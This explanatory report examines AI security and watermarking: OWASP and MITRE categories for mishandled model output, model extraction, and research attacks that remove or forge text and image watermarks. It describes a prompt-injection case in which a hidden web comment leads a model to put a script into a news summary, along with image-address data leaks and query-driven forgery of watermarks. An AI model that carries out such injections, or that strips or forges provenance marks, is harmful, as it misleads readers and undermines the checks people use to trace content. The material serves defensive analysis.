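Suppose an employee steals the secret key to a text watermark. The thief can write a fake flood warning that carries the mark, and the detector will find the mark, as it was designed to. The thief doesn't need to search for an input that confuses the detector. The provider has to replace the key, because making the detector more robust would not help. Vassilev and colleagues would leave the theft itself to conventional cybersecurity.

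An attacker who instead estimates the watermark's pattern from many queries does something close to model extraction (NISTAML.031). Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy compromise and say it is often a step towards another attack. A single forgery made this way would need two entries, one for the attack on the generator and one for the attack on the detector. A security team that looked only under evasion would protect the detector but might leave the generator open to unlimited queries.

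Forgery can also harm people who have nothing to do with the detector. A forger who puts a provider's watermark on a libel harms the provider and the person libelled, but a third company may run the detector. In the fraud example, the bank that relies on the classifier loses the money. This difference alone does not prevent forgery from being classed as evasion, because Vassilev and colleagues already include impersonation in that class. They describe printed spectacle frames that can make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer as somebody else, who also has nothing to do with the system.

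A bigger problem is that the remedies for evasion would not help the provider prove that it had not generated the libel, or help the libelled person get a false attribution withdrawn. Vassilev and colleagues recommend training on adversarial examples, averaging a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input, and proving mathematically that small changes to the input cannot alter the model's answer. These are all measures for whoever builds the model.

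Evasion is least useful as a category when signed metadata is lost. If a social network strips the record from a photograph, the verifier correctly reports that it found no record. No model has made an error, and the network may not have intended harm, whereas NIST's definition requires deliberate interference. An attacker also cannot make small edits to a signed file until it crosses a threshold, as with a watermark score, because any edit makes the signature check fail. Yet the recipient still loses the evidence of the photograph's origin, just as after a successful watermark removal.

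## Model outputs as untrusted data, and watermarks as evidence of copying

When a photograph loses its signed record, the harm falls on the person who wanted to check it. The entry on outputs in OWASP's top ten for applications built on large language models concerns harm to the software that receives a model's answer, even when the answer is exactly what the model produced. Watermarks appear elsewhere in the list, as a way to catch people who copy models.

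### How generated text becomes a command

OWASP's category *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass a language model's output to other components without properly checking, cleaning or encoding it. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to additional functions.

Suppose the news site puts each flood summary straight into a web page. A web page is text in which certain characters, such as angle brackets, introduce instructions to the browser. An attacker posts a comment on a page that the model reads and hides in it a request to add a short script to the summary. The model includes the script, and the site's software inserts the whole summary below the headline. When a reader opens the page, the browser cannot distinguish the model's text from the journalists', so it runs the script as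 if the site had written it. The script can then read the page or act in the reader's account. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS.

The usual remedy is output encoding. Before inserting the summary, the site's software replaces each angle bracket with a code that the browser displays as a bracket. The reader sees some strange text in the middle of a flood warning, but the browser doesn't run it.

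Different software treats different characters as special, so OWASP recommends encoding the output for where it will be used. In one of its examples, a user asks a chat feature to write a database query that deletes every table, and the application runs the query without checking it. In another, a chatbot passes its response directly to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. Output that reaches a system shell, which runs typed commands, can give an attacker control of the server.

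OWASP also recommends parameterised queries, which send the database a fixed command and treat anything the model supplies as a value. This works if the model supplies only a value, such as the name of a river. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command to protect, so the application has to restrict what the query can do. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running SQL database queries directly from a model, and recommends limiting the application's privileges so that a mistake does less damage.

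A signature on the flood summary would not protect the browser, because the provider signed the text with the script included and nobody changed it on the way, so the site's check succeeds. The threat here is the output itself, rather than an intruder who alters it, as in the hospital diagnosis. The same summary would be harmless in a program that displays only plain characters, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing where it will be displayed.

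A site that uses both defences should verify the signature on the summary as it arrived, and then encode a copy for the page. Encoding changes the characters, so a site that encodes first will reject a genuine summary. Encoding doesn't affect a watermark in the choice of words, since the reader still sees the same words.

Model output can cause harm even when no attacker has influenced the prompt. OWASP warns that a model writing code may invent the name of a software package. A developer who trusts the suggestion may then download malware that an attacker has published under that name.

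The OWASP AI Exchange covers the same problem under "output contains conventional injection" and adds a case that involves no script. A manipulated model can put private data into the address of an image. When the browser tries to fetch the image, it sends the data to whoever runs the server at that address. The Exchange acknowledges that this is not injection by the classic definition, but includes it because the browser still acts on the text.

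MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists the underlying flaw as CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*. The entry covers products that use a generative AI component but do not adequately check that its output fits the product's "security, content, or privacy policy". This is broader than OWASP's category. For example, a children's app that displays an obscene poem has the weakness even though no code runs.

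MITRE's *CWE-1426*, however, discourages analysts from assigning its number to real vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only three, but given MITRE's advice, this is not evidence that the weakness is rare. One of the three, in GitHub Copilot and the Visual Studio Code editor, let an authorised attacker bypass a security feature. Another was in Mattermost, a workplace chat program, which did not restrict the domains that its language model could contact. According to GCVE, a logged-in user could exploit this through prompt injection to extract data from a server that the victim could reach.

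### From second place to tenth

OWASP has changed the name of the entry once and its number twice. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, compares the three editions. These are the risks that matter here:

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper output handling ("insecure" in 2023) | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
| Misinformation ("overreliance" in 2023) | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |
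| Model theft | LLM10 | Part of LLM10, unbounded consumption | Part of LLM06, unbounded consumption |

The label "LLM10" has meant model theft, unbounded consumption and improper output handling in successive editions, so a security report that cites it without a year is ambiguous.

The 2026 edition came out on 3 August, a month before the press announcement. OWASP had ranked the entries in earlier editions only by a vote of practitioners. For this edition, ReversingLabs (2026) reports, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. About 86% of them (6,639) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team had enough data to influence its decisions for the first time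 in three years.

Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth, the largest fall in the list. The security company Invicti argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the risks above it became more urgent and that this one did not shrink. That is plausible, because a ranking shows only relative positions, and OWASP widened the entry in the same edition. The entry now includes terminals and code editors that obey control sequences in a model's output, and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources the output mentions. Respan adds insecure code that programming assistants write at scale.

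The incident count is also an imperfect measure of risk. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the count alone, but OWASP kept it first. The project's leaders think that security teams work so hard to prevent injection that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. They may be right, but this is hard to test because a rare risk would also produce few records. Some incidents are hard to classify, too. The script in the flood summary depended on both an injected instruction and a site that failed to encode the result, so an analyst could reasonably file the incident under either entry.

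### Wrong output and unsafe use

OWASP's entry on misinformation covers output that is wrong but credible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that could influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. According to Respan's summary, OWASP classes wrong output as misinformation and the unsafe use of output as improper output handling.

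Either can happen without the other. A model might accurately summarise a programming tutorial and include the tutorial's sample script, which then runs in the reader's browser because the site handled the summary badly. If a summary gives the wrong river level and the site encodes it correctly, the reader gets a false warning on a secure page.

The remedies differ too. For misinformation, OWASP recommends tying answers to authoritative, current sources and checking claims before acting on them, because encoding cannot correct a wrong river level. The misinformation entry also doesn't require an attacker, so it covers a false river level that a model generates without any interference, which NIST would not count as an integrity violation.

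Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top based on incidents, the widest disagreement in the 2026 edition. It ended up seventh. Invicti attributes the gap to many teams still thinking of misinformation as a user believing a chatbot, although software now acts on models' answers directly. In its example, a programming assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

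### Four places for a watermark

OWASP's advice on watermarks appears under theft. A thief can copy a model by breaking into a server and taking its parameters, or by using the model normally, collecting many questions and answers, and training another model on them. Researchers call this second method model extraction or, when the copy learns from a larger model's answers, distillation. The AI Exchange calls it model exfiltration. OWASP recommends watermarks against both methods but keeps changing what should carry the mark:

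| Entry | Kind of copying | What carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| ML05:2023, model theft | Someone gains access to the parameters | The model's code and training data |
| LLM10:2023, model theft | Someone steals or clones a language model | OWASP does not specify |
| LLM10:2025, unbounded consumption | Someone clones the model by querying it | The outputs |
| LLM06:2026, unbounded consumption | Someone clones the model by querying it | Respan's summary has no watermark |
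| AI Exchange, #MODEL WATERMARKING | Someone steals or clones the model | The trained model |

The first entry is the oddest. The Japanese edition, *ML05:2023 モデル盗用 (Model Theft)*, says the attack happens when an attacker gains access to a model's parameters, yet OWASP recommends watermarking the model's code and training data to trace the theft and hold the attacker responsible. A thief who takes only the parameters has neither the code nor the data. A watermark in the training data could still help if it left a recognisable trace in the trained model, but one in the code would identify only a copied program.

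The 2023 list for language models recommended using a watermarking framework without specifying what to mark. The eighth control in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is more specific. It recommends watermarking frameworks "to embed and detect unauthorized use of LLM outputs", which presumably means embedding a mark in the outputs and detecting their unauthorised use. The entry covers attackers who query a model to build a partial replica and those who use it to generate training data for another model. A mark in the outputs suits both cases, but it would not identify a stolen parameter file.

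By 2026, theft was only one part of an OWASP entry that is mostly about cost. Respan's summary of the controls lists timeouts and limits on input size, requests and spending. It doesn't mention watermarks, but OWASP may still include them, since a summary can leave controls out.

OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange, is the clearest source on watermarks as evidence of copying. It advises owners to "embed a hidden, secret marker into a trained model" to prove ownership after a theft rather than to prevent one. The marker should survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and pruning, which removes less important parts of the model. It should also leave no doubt about who owns the model when several parties claim it.

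The differences matter when someone has to prove copying. If a rival copies the hospital's diagnosis model file for file, a mark in the model should identify the copy. If the rival instead submits 100,000 X-rays and trains a new model on the diagnoses, that mark may not carry over. A mark in the outputs wouldn't help either, because a one-word answer such as "pneumonia" has no room for one. The hospital could plant a few deliberately wrong answers and look for them in the copy, but patients could then receive wrong diagnoses.

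### How an owner checks a suspected copy

An owner who can obtain the suspect model's weights can check them directly for a watermark. The checking software uses a secret key to determine which weights to read and how to turn them into a string of bits, and the owner compares this string with the one originally hidden in their own model. More often, the owner can only send the suspect model questions over the internet.

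In that situation, the owner needs a mark in the model's behaviour. Suppose a company sells a model that sorts pictures into ten classes. During training, the company adds 20 strange pictures that no customer would submit, draws a label for each at random and teaches the model to return those labels. Later it sends the 20 pictures to a suspected copy. An unrelated model would have a one in ten chance of matching each label, so it should match about two of the 20. The probability that it would match 10 or more is about 7 in a million.

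This calculation is convincing only if the company fixed the labels beforehand. Otherwise, anyone could query a rival's model with 20 pictures, write down the answers and present them as a secret mark. The company can prevent this dispute by giving a third party a hash of the pictures and labels before it releases the model. The hash reveals nothing useful about the pictures, but the company can later use it to prove that it has not replaced them.

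Even a good match has limits as evidence. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Watermarking and Theft Detection* warns that watermarks can slightly reduce a model's performance, that attackers may find them, and that how well they work depends heavily on the type of model and task. The law on such evidence is still developing, and an owner may need other proof of theft, such as access records showing that a former employee downloaded the file.

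Extraction is much harder to prove this way. An attacker who trains a new model on the original's answers to ordinary pictures never submits the 20 strange ones, so their labels are not in the new model's training data. OWASP gives this as the main limitation of model watermarks. More advanced methods tie the mark to features of ordinary inputs, so that a copy learns the mark along with the task.

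### Traces of one model's output in another

An output watermark can also provide evidence that a text-generating model has been copied. Suppose a provider marks its answers by favouring words from a secret list, and a competitor trains a smaller model, often called the student, to imitate a million of those answers. The student learns grammar and facts from them, but may also pick up some of the preference for the listed words. The provider may then find a trace of the watermark in text the student generates, even though the competitor never copied the provider's key or serving software.

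The trace is usually weaker than the original, so the provider needs more text to find it. If half of all words are on the list, 10,000 words of unrelated text should contain about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50. A student that uses listed words 52% of the time would produce 5,200, which is four standard deviations above the average and would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In a text of 400 words, the same student would produce 208 instead of the expected 200, which is well within normal variation. These figures assume that each word is chosen independently. Since models repeat themselves, the provider should count a recurring phrase only once, or it may mistake repetition for a watermark.

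In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this evidence survives deliberate attempts to avoid it. A student model can inherit the watermark of the model whose outputs it was trained on. Rewriting the training text to target the watermark removed the inherited mark thoroughly, as did counteracting the mark while the student generated text. The second method preserved what the student had learned and needed little extra computation. An output watermark may therefore expose copying by someone who doesn't try to remove it, but the absence of a watermark doesn't show that no copying took place.

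A positive result can also mislead. People post chatbot answers on websites, and companies collect text from websites to train their models, so a student might have learned the provider's watermark without its developer ever querying the provider's model. The test can show that marked text influenced the student, but not how that text reached it. To accuse a competitor of extraction, the provider would also want records of accounts that submitted unusually many or unusually varied questions, a pattern the AI Exchange advises operators to monitor.

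### The case for treating watermarks as a theft control

Extraction is difficult to prevent because it looks like ordinary use. OWASP says that if attackers can reach a model that allows intensive use, the owner will typically struggle to protect it. Heavy or unusual use may suggest that someone is copying the model, but a researcher or a large customer might behave the same way. Rate limits slow legitimate users as well as attackers. With a watermark, the owner can still test for copying after the answers have left the server.

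Copying a model can cause harm beyond lost sales. OWASP notes that an attacker can practise evasion on a copied model without triggering the original's rate limits or alarms. It also cites a February 2026 claim by the AI company Anthropic that competitors could use extraction to produce models without the original's safeguards against harmful content. If so, being able to trace a copy has some value for public safety, although tracing it would not restore the safeguards.

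Listing the watermark under theft also gives a security team a clear reason to install it, because the team knows what it wants to protect, who might take it and what proof it would need. Readers who want to know where a flood warning came from have a different problem, which a list of threats to an application's owner can reasonably leave out.

### The watermark as a target

None of the 2023 or 2025 entries compared here treats an attack on the watermark as a threat. ML05 lists watermarking as a defence, along with encryption, access control and backups. The 2025 entry on unbounded consumption has six attack scenarios, from oversized inputs to functional replication, but none involves an attempt to defeat the watermark. The 2025 entry on improper output handling does not mention watermarks.

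The AI Exchange comes closest to treating watermark removal and forgery as threats. It requires that a watermark survive fine-tuning and pruning, which implies that someone may try to remove it, and its warning about competing claims implies that someone may try to forge one. But OWASP presents resistance to both as a quality of a well-designed watermark. It does not list either as a named threat with its own controls, so a team that searches the Exchange by threat will not find them.

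None of the ten titles in the 2026 edition mentions watermarks, and neither Invicti nor Respan reports an attack on one in its account of the entries. Some of the revisions are related, though. Data and model poisoning now includes fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour, and the same technique could remove a model watermark. Supply chain now covers a model file that is not what it claims to be. Respan points out that a model's documentation may describe its provenance without guaranteeing it, and that signatures and file hashes are better evidence. These checks don't establish the origin of the text a model writes.

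OWASP avoided adding categories in 2026 because it thought thin new ones would splinter the list. It placed new attacks within existing entries instead, and could have done the same with watermark attacks. But it would have found little reason to in the incident data, because vulnerability databases record flaws in software products, and someone can paraphrase a watermarked text without exploiting one.

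CWE-1426 does not cover watermark removal either. If a company's policy requires a watermark on every generated image, and its software publishes an unmarked one without checking, the software arguably has that weakness because the check is missing. A stranger who removes the watermark after publication does not affect the company's validation.

This omission matters in practice because a watermark that works well as evidence of copying may be poorly set up as evidence of origin. A provider looking for copied models can keep its detector private and run it only on a few suspects, but readers who want to check a flood warning need a detector they can use themselves. A copyist could also use that public detector to check whether any trace of the watermark remains in the student model's answers.

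## Watermark removal and forgery as threats of their own

Attackers can use a public watermark detector as easily as readers can. Some, such as a student handing in a generated essay, want the watermark to disappear, while others need it to stay because they hope to discredit the provider. Researchers therefore study removal and forgery as separate threats, and their experiments show how much access each attack requires.

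### What attackers want and what they have

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, use "robustness" for a watermark's ability to survive accidental or deliberate changes to an image, and "security" for its resistance to forgery and misuse. They warn that even a robust watermark is unreliable without security. Zhao and colleagues also list resistance to removal and resistance to forgery as separate requirements.

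Key extraction is usually a step towards watermark removal or forgery. The attacker tries to learn the secret key or, more often, the pattern it produces, and can then avoid that pattern or copy it into new content. Researchers often call this watermark stealing. The attacker works only from what the system shows its users, rather than breaking into a server to take the key.

Cao and colleagues assume, as cryptographers usually do, that the method may be public as long as the key is secret. What an attacker can do then depends on what else they have:

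| The attacker has | Removal | Forgery | Key extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only marked content | Paraphrase the text, regenerate the image or add a second watermark | Change a few words, or transfer the mark from one image to another | Average many images to expose a pattern that never changes |
| Answers from a detector | Keep the changes that lower the score | Keep the changes that raise the score | Work out which words the key favours |
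| Knowledge of the method | Choose the attack that works best against it | Copy a pattern estimated from many outputs | Estimate the pattern from many outputs |
| The key | Check each change privately | Mark any content at all | Nothing left to learn |

An attacker may have several of these at once. The table also leaves out access to the provider's model, which affects how much effort an attack takes.

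### The green list and its test

*BiMark* (2025), a watermarking scheme, takes its main idea from the green list, which it credits to Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023). Before the model picks a token, the serving software combines a secret key with the previous token to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for that pair. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes every green token somewhat more likely. Because the lists depend on the previous token, a word can be green after "river" and red after "the".

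In the default settings that Pang and colleagues used, half the vocabulary is green and the software multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. This raises a 50% chance of a green token to 88%. But a red token that had a 99% chance, as "Kingdom" might after "United", still has about a 93% chance. The mark therefore builds up where several next words are plausible.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

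z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give. The bottom line is the standard deviation of that count in unmarked text, so z is the surplus measured in standard deviations.

Suppose the flood summary has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green and the detector reports a watermark at a score of 4 or more. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the summary has 140, its score is 40 divided by 7.07, or 5.66, and the detector reports the watermark. Somebody then paraphrases the summary, choosing most of the new words without regard to the green list. The count drops to 110 and the score to 1.41, which is below the threshold, so the detector reports nothing. About 8% of unmarked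 texts would score at least as high.

Length matters too. A 50-token warning with the same 70% share of green tokens would score only 2.83, even if nobody had touched it.

The score relies on an approximation of how green tokens are distributed in ordinary text. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this test wrongly flagged 56, 34 and 12 of 500 texts at three settings, all more than the theory predicted. The paper was promoting a rival test, and error rates that high imply score thresholds far below 4, but a provider should still measure false positives on real text before accusing anyone. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids the approximation by choosing each token's colour independently, which allows an exact calculation.

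### Three words that reverse a warning

Suppose the attacker changes only "rising" to "falling", "unsafe" to "safe" and "leave" to "stay" in the summary. If each word is one token, each change can turn that token red. It also changes the lists for the next token, which may turn red too. The three changes can therefore remove at most six green tokens. Even then, the summary has 134 green tokens and a score of 4.81, so the detector still reports the provider's watermark on a warning that now gives the opposite advice.

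In the worst case for the attacker, replacing one word loses six green tokens. The average loss is only 1.2, because each of the six affected tokens had a 70% chance of being green before the change and has a 50% chance afterwards. At that average rate, the attacker could replace about 29 scattered words before the expected score fell to 4.

Adding words is even easier. For a variant with one fixed green list, Pang and colleagues proved a limit on how much text an attacker can insert while keeping the expected score above the detection threshold. With a threshold of 4, the limit is (z/4)² − 1 times the original length, where z is the original text's score. At a score of 5.66, the attacker could almost double the length of the text. A stronger watermark leaves room for more insertions, so at a score of 8 the additions could be three times as long as the original.

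In 2024, researchers inserted offensive words at random positions in watermarked text from Llama 2. They could typically add more than 20% of the original length before the detector stopped recognizing the watermark. After the attack, OpenAI's moderation model had a median confidence above 0.8 that the text broke its rules, compared with an average of about 0.01 before. The fluent edits to the Alan Turing biography are more dangerous because they look normal, whereas random insults would probably make a reader suspicious.

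Pang and colleagues define robustness by the number of edits a watermark survives, regardless of how those edits change the meaning. A detector that is robust to three changed words therefore has to accept the reversed flood warning. Raising the threshold to 5 would catch this forgery, but the detector would also miss a genuine summary with 135 green tokens, and the watermark would be easier to remove.

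Some researchers have tried to tie the green list to the meaning of the text. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), this often fails against piggyback edits because the models that summarise a sentence's meaning can miss small edits that change it greatly. Training such a model on edits that distort meaning has improved the results.

### A second signal that breaks easily

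*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts two signals into the same words. The robust signal depends on the previous token, as in an ordinary green list. The fragile signal depends on all the text so far, so changing one word scrambles the fragile lists for everything after it. The detector reports the text as intact if it finds both signals, and as tampered with if it finds only the robust one.

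The flood summary shows why this works. Suppose, for simplicity, that the fragile signal is also a plain green list, with 140 green tokens out of 200. If somebody changes a word after the 50th token, the first 50 tokens still include 35 green ones, but the other 150 contain only about 75. The total is then about 110, and the fragile score falls to 1.41, while the robust score barely changes.

In tests on two small language models, this method flagged between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts and wrongly flagged 1% of intact ones. None of the four ordinary watermarks tested flagged more than 23.1% of the altered texts. After paraphrasing, the detector traced between 78.9% and 92.4% of texts to the model. The provider can adjust the balance between the signals. In one set of tests, giving the robust signal more weight raised detection after paraphrasing from 82.0% to 92.4% but lowered detection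 of texts with a reversed sentiment from 99.4% to 97.2%.

Harmless formatting changes could cause constant false alarms, so the software removes invisible characters, evens out spacing and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets before computing either signal. When 30% of eligible letters were swapped for lookalikes, 100% of texts were traced to the model with this step and 33.6% without it. An earlier scheme, Bileve, hid a digital signature in the words themselves. Its check failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts because splitting the delivered text into tokens again did not always give the original tokens.

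The tests are less reassuring for the three-word attack, which changes only 1.5% of a 200-word text. They allowed the attacker to change between 5% and 30% of the words, or replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random. Changes near the end are also harder to detect. In the simplified example, if the change comes after the 180th token, the fragile score is still 5.09, well above 4. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such edits disturb only the last part of the signal and suggest scoring the ending separately. The detector also can't distinguish a malicious change from a journalist's cut, so it would label many honest quotations "tampered".

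### What a public detector gives away

An attacker who can query a detector can forge or remove a watermark without starting from a genuine summary. Pang and colleagues generated new text one token at a time and checked the detector's score for several candidate tokens at each step. They forged the mark by choosing tokens that raised the score and removed it by choosing tokens that lowered it. With five candidates and half the vocabulary green, the chance that at least one candidate is red is 97%, so an attacker removing the mark rarely has to accept an awkward word.

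Removal succeeded every time against the green-list watermark and forgery succeeded 98% of the time, with fewer than three queries per token on average. Forging a 200-token flood warning would take about 590 queries, which is a small number for a public website and far fewer than the million that one earlier forgery method required.

Their defence adds random noise to the score. The detector derives the noise from a secret key and the submitted text, so resubmitting a text returns the same noisy score and the attacker can't average the noise away. In tests, the forgery success rate fell from 98% to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The defence worked less well against removal, because an attacker who can't interpret the scores ends up choosing words more or less at random, which also weakens a watermark. Pang and colleagues add that a forger might get around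 the noise by changing several words at once, though this would take many more queries.

### Forging an image watermark from one picture

Forging a watermark on an image can require even less. A diffusion model starts from random noise, a long list of numbers, and gradually removes the noise to make an image. Some watermarks set the signs of the starting numbers in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then uses the key to look for the pattern.

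Anyone with a similar model can run the generation process backwards too. An attacker can recover the approximate starting noise of one marked picture and reuse it without learning the key. "Reprompting" generates a new picture from that noise. "Imprinting" slightly adjusts an existing photograph until running it backwards gives similar noise. A real photograph of a flood can then carry an AI provider's watermark, and anyone who wants to deny the flood can cite the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

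In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the reprompting and imprinting attacks, which Müller and colleagues had published the year before, on two watermarks designed so that nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The detectors accepted 92.2% to 96.9% of reprompted forgeries when the attacker had the provider's own model, and 69.2% to 86.6% when the attacker had an older one. They accepted at least 98% of imprinted photographs in either case, although there were only 100 of these per setting because they take a long time to make. Hiding the pattern from observers thus did very little to stop forgery.

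SemBind, an earlier defence, links the pattern of positive and negative numbers to what the picture shows. It still accepted up to 61.4% of reprompted forgeries. The forgeries it rejected looked like ordinary unmarked pictures, so the provider would not have known that anyone was attacking its watermark.

Wang and colleagues call their own scheme "forgery-evident". It uses the size of each starting number, which the two watermarks leave to chance. The software first generates a draft picture and reduces its content to a 128-bit summary. It writes the summary into the sizes of the numbers, with a great deal of redundancy, and generates the final picture from the result. A forger who reuses the noise also copies the summary of the original picture, and that summary will not match the forgery. The detector can reach four verdicts:

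| Verdict | What the detector found |
|---|---|
| Watermarked | The mark, and a summary that matches the picture |
| Forged | The mark, with a summary of some other picture or signs that somebody replaced the summary |
| Unverified | The mark, but no readable summary, usually after heavy processing |
| Unwatermarked | No mark |

Only a result of "forged" alerts the provider. The recovered noise also contains a serial number that identifies which of the provider's pictures the forger started from.

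The new detector accepted at most 1.8% of reprompted forgeries on pictures generated from short everyday captions. It accepted 10.0% to 13.4% on prompts that people had written for image generators, which differed more from its training data. It accepted no imprinted photographs and flagged at least 98% of them as forged. At least 99% of genuine pictures passed, and no more than 1.0% caused a false alarm even after blurring, compression and similar processing.

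The main weakness is that the summary is coarse. Wang and colleagues admit that it can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. If a forger changed only the number on the river gauge in a generated picture of a flooded street, the picture would therefore probably still pass verification. This is the image equivalent of a piggyback edit.

The network that computes the summary must also remain secret. When the researchers gave the attacker a copy, the detector accepted up to 82.6% of forgeries. An extra check stopped those attacks, but the researchers did not test it against forgers who had adapted to it. The detector also can't be open to unrestricted public use, since a forger could use its results to learn about the network. Generating a picture takes 6 seconds instead of 3.

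### Removal by adding a second watermark

Removing a watermark from an image can be easier than forging one. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) tried to remove watermarks just by adding another on top. They reasoned that embedding and removing a watermark are almost the same task, since both change the image imperceptibly in a way that alters a detector's output. They tested six watermarks as attacks on eight watermarks, using two image datasets.

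When a tool had added the first watermark to a finished image, applying the same method again usually damaged that watermark the most. A method called ZoDiac worked best against watermarks that the generator had built in.

An attacker would have to know which method the provider used, so Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise it from the picture alone. With 500 examples of each kind, it was right 95.3% of the time on pictures like its training data and 87.8% of the time on pictures from a second collection. It wrongly saw a watermark in about a third of the unmarked pictures in the second collection, but this mistake would only lead the attacker to add an unnecessary second mark. A provider should therefore not assume that attackers can't identify its method.

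They then combined the classifier with the choice of attack. The table gives the share of pictures from the second collection in which the original detector still found its mark, at a false positive rate of 1%. For comparison, it also has the lowest share left by any of four attacks that regenerate the picture with another model:

| Original watermark | After a second watermark | After the best regeneration attack |
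|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Stable Signature | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Video Seal | 4.6% | 11.0% |
| StegaStamp | 22.2% | 90.2% |
| Tree-Ring | 28.0% | 92.6% |
| ZoDiac | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| WAM | 86.2% | 1.4% |
| RoSteALS | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Bulychev and colleagues call this a generic removal strategy, which is too broad, because WAM mostly survived it and RoSteALS almost always did. But the attack was far more effective than regeneration against StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, with the regeneration attacks kept at settings that generally did no more damage to the picture. The eight watermarks tested did not include the two that Wang and colleagues had used, so the results don't cover those.

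RoSteALS also shows that removal can be partial. Its detector still found a watermark in nearly every picture, but read only 74.9% of the hidden message's bits correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and the error correction in such schemes typically needs about 90%. A verifier could therefore tell that a picture had a watermark but could not read the message, which might have named the provider.

Detectors could also read the attacker's message in the second watermark almost perfectly, so whoever marked the picture last might claim to own it. That is a false claim of ownership rather than forgery of the provider's mark, since the new message belongs to the attacker. But if anyone can run the embedding tool and choose the message, an attacker could presumably use the same attack to forge the provider's mark by entering the provider's identifier.

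### What the impossibility result assumes

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that, under two assumptions, "strong" watermarks cannot exist, even if the key and the method are both secret. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the content.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good response to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Over many steps, these changes must also be able to lead from any good response to practically any other.

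An attacker can try to remove the watermark from a flood summary by making a small change, keeping it if the summary is still good, and repeating. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all good flood summaries, regardless of the starting point. A detector with few false positives must classify nearly all of those summaries as unmarked, because otherwise it would often flag human writing. It will therefore almost certainly classify the attacker's summary as unmarked too.

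Both assumptions can fail. If the judge is poor, the river levels in the summary can drift until they are wrong, and small changes may not lead from one good answer to another if the good answers are very different. The number of steps also matters. The usual reply is that real attackers have limited time and patience, so a watermark is still useful if removing it takes a lot of effort or spoils the content. In 2024, Pang and colleagues similarly objected that removal by paraphrasing needed either extra training that could harm the writing or a high-quality model to check the result.

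Newer experiments support this reply for text. When Feng and colleagues ran texts through a standard paraphrasing model, detectors still recognised between 78% and 98% of them, depending on the watermark, the language model and the type of text. However, this test used only one rewrite, while the proof allows an unlimited sequence of changes. The reply is much weaker for images, because adding a second watermark defeated several schemes with little damage to the picture. It also weakens for text as language models improve, because a capable model without a watermark can both judge and edit the text.

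The proof applies only to removal. It does not help an attacker put a provider's mark on text the provider never generated, and a digital signature already makes exact forgery practically impossible without the private key. A provider that has given up on stopping determined attackers from removing its watermark can still try to prevent forgery.

### Why one category is not enough

A team that measured watermark removal and forgery with one number could easily make a bad decision, even though both could count as evasion, in opposite directions. Pang and colleagues tested switching between several keys, a common defence against key extraction. With one key, an attacker who had collected 2.2 million tokens from the marked model could forge its watermark 91% of the time. Three keys reduced this to 13%, and more than seven reduced it almost to zero.

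Using multiple keys to defend against forgery made removal easier. Each key favours different words, so an attacker who sends the same prompt many times can largely average out these preferences and see the model's unmarked choices. Removal succeeded 36.2% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven. A security team that considered only forgery would have chosen eight keys and left the watermark easy to remove. The researchers found no number of keys that dealt with both attacks and recommended limiting how quickly users can send queries.

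The two attacks also harm different people. Removing the mark from a generated picture of a flooded hospital harms those who believe the picture, and the provider may never hear about it. Forging the mark may get the provider blamed for a picture it did not make, or lead people to dismiss a photographer's genuine picture as AI. The photographer then needs a way to challenge the detector's result. Wang and colleagues overlook this case when they argue that a forgery hurts the provider and that only the provider can respond, though their argument is right about a faked scandal.

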